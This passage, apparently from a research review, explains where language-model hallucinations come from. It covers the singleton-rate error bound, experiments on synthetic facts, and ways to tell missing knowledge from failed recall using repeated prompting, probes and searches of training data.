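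| Training examples | Term that depends on N | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the value is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

The familiar summary, that a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 20%, therefore describes the limit for a very large dataset and a calibrated model. If δ were 0.02, the last value would be 16%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly tight in their setting.

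That setting requires each question to have one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so that no pattern could help the model work it out. It also requires training data without errors, only one way to write each fact, and test questions from the same distribution as the training examples. Birthdays meet these conditions fairly well, but spouses and birthplaces meet them less well because a person's name or nationality narrows the options.

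A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated. If the training data always give an answer, the model's δ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could lower its training loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. Later training to follow instructions can make δ larger, so the bound applies mainly to base models.

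It is also hard to apply to real text. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the original theory treats paraphrases as one statement. An exact-match count would treat a fact that appears twice in different words as two singletons and overstate the rate. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of plausible unseen statements, although a further assumption removes this dependence.

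Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used film facts to test the relationship. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts were repeated and trained bigram models, which choose each entry from the previous one alone. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate can be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also increased. Some of these errors reflect the simplicity of bigram models, which are prone to joining parts of different films. In further experiments that included fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The repetition made the models overconfident about some true facts, which is the kind of miscalibration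 the bound allows.

None of this identifies which answers are wrong. The errors might not even be about the people who appear once, because a model could memorise all their birthdays.

### Models whose training data are known exactly

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided the search problem in *How do language models learn facts?* by inventing the facts. They generated people with unique names and six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer, and wrote biographies from sentence templates. For each person, they kept some templates out of training. A model that correctly completes a sentence made from one of those templates must have learned the fact, since it has never seen the sentence. Most of the models had 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

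Learning took place in three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value is, for example what share of people were born in Shanghai.
2. Its performance then stopped improving, at the level of an ideal model with no information about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.
3. It began to associate particular people with their attributes.

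During the plateau, the model has read about these people, often repeatedly, but can recall almost nothing about them. So a model can be trained on a fact without learning it even weakly. The model also develops the attention patterns it later uses for recall during this period. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

Before the third phase, the model spread its probability over the possible values for every person. Once it could recall facts about people in the training data, it also began to hallucinate, making confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. Spreading probability evenly over them gives a loss of log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, per prediction. A model that puts 90% on one wrong city and divides the rest evenly among the others has a loss of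 about 11 bits, which is worse than that of a model with no information about anybody.

The model's confidence was still lower on average for unseen people than for people in the training data, so in this artificial setting its output does contain some information about whether it was trained on a person. Zucchet and colleagues describe the difference as detectable across a population, which is a weaker claim than being able to classify each answer.

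Later training can also erase facts. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on facts about new people made its performance on the original people collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same behaviour, so fine-tuning probably damaged the stored associations. A search of the original training data would therefore find facts that the final model has lost.

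In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) also controlled the training data and studied only errors where the correct answer appeared verbatim in it. A model had to be about ten times larger than usually considered optimal for a given amount of computation to hallucinate on at most 5% of the training data. Larger models made fewer errors of this kind, but their remaining errors were harder to detect.

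Models like these would allow the comparison missing from the test on new songs. Researchers could train a small model on synthetic biographies, select people whose biographies were in the training data but whose facts the model cannot recall, and check whether any probe distinguishes them from people who were not in the data.

### Separating ignorance from failed recall

For ordinary models, the usual approach is to ask the same question repeatedly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) obtained six answers to each question by the same procedure as in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They classed the model as lacking the knowledge if none of the answers contained the correct one, and as having it if all six did. They excluded questions for which one to five answers were correct.

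They then repeated the known questions with altered prompts. Some prompts contained wrong answers to other questions, while the mildest only asked for factual and precise answers. The three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got 4 to 24% of the known questions wrong. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when given the mildest prompt.

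Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on known questions, but only 1 to 3% of the errors from ignorance. The direction of this gap is partly due to the labels, because a question counts as "known" if at least one other prompt produces the right answer. The size of the gap still helps anyone deciding whether to reword a question or look for a source.

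Simhi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Accuracy was 60 to 70% when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% with the other prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. Hidden states therefore contain some information about the cause of an error, but too little to diagnose single answers reliably. They attributed an error to ignorance if the model had failed six attempts at the question, regardless of whether the training data contained the fact.

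#### Answers that never come out

Six attempts may be far too few. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They measure a model's knowledge by how well a score ranks its candidate answers:

K = share of (correct, incorrect) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

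They compared a linear probe on hidden states with scores based on the model's output, such as the probability of an answer or the probability that the model calls it true. The probe ranked answers better in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its average relative advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the candidates by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave BMW a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, but the probe put "Volvo Buses" first. (The model did occasionally answer "Volvo" in this case.)

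This is good evidence that repeated sampling can miss facts a model has retained, though a high rank does not prove that the model was trained on the fact. A probe might rank a French author highly for a French title even if the model has no record of who wrote the book. The correct answer was also the only candidate that the model had not generated. Adding wrong answers that the model did not generate would show whether this difference alone can raise a candidate's rank.

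Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts the models had not encoded, a much smaller share than of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. They also found that models that struggled to produce an answer to a reversed question could often pick it from a list. If a model gets the right answer by reasoning or by choosing from a list, it is more likely that it had encoded the fact but failed to recall it, although a list also makes guessing easier.

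### Combining the three kinds of evidence

Searching the training data, prompting the model repeatedly and using a probe have different weaknesses, so together they can distinguish cases that no single method can. Prompting here includes sampling several answers, rewording the question, having the model reason, and supplying the original context up to the answer.

| Training data | Prompting and probe | Likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
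|---|---|---|---|
| A passage states the correct answer | Some prompt produces it | The model retained the fact but failed to recall it | Whether it used this passage or inferred the answer |
| A passage states the correct answer | No prompt produces it, but the probe ranks it first | The fact is probably retained but very hard to produce | Whether the probe relied on related clues |
| A passage states the correct answer | Both fail | Training left no usable trace, or the tests cannot reach it | Which of the two |
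| The search finds no passage | Both fail | The fact is probably unseen | Whether the search missed a paraphrase or a translation |
| The search finds no passage | Some prompt produces the correct answer | The search missed a passage, or the model guessed or inferred | Which of these |
| A passage states the model's false answer | The model repeats it | The model may have learned an error from its data | Whether that passage was the cause |

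The third row is the hardest to resolve because a model that has lost a fact gives the same results on every test as one that retains it in a form no known prompt or probe can reach.

In practice, nearly all of these tests also require the correct answer. Simhi and colleagues needed it to count successes, Gekhman and colleagues to add it to the candidates, and anyone searching the training data needs it to recognise a passage that states the fact. Together, the tests are therefore suited to auditing a model on questions with known answers, or to producing better labels for training a detector. When a user asks a new question, a system can only search for the subject and the answer the model gave. Finding no passage that supports that answer is a reason to check it, but does not show whether the correct answer was in the training data.
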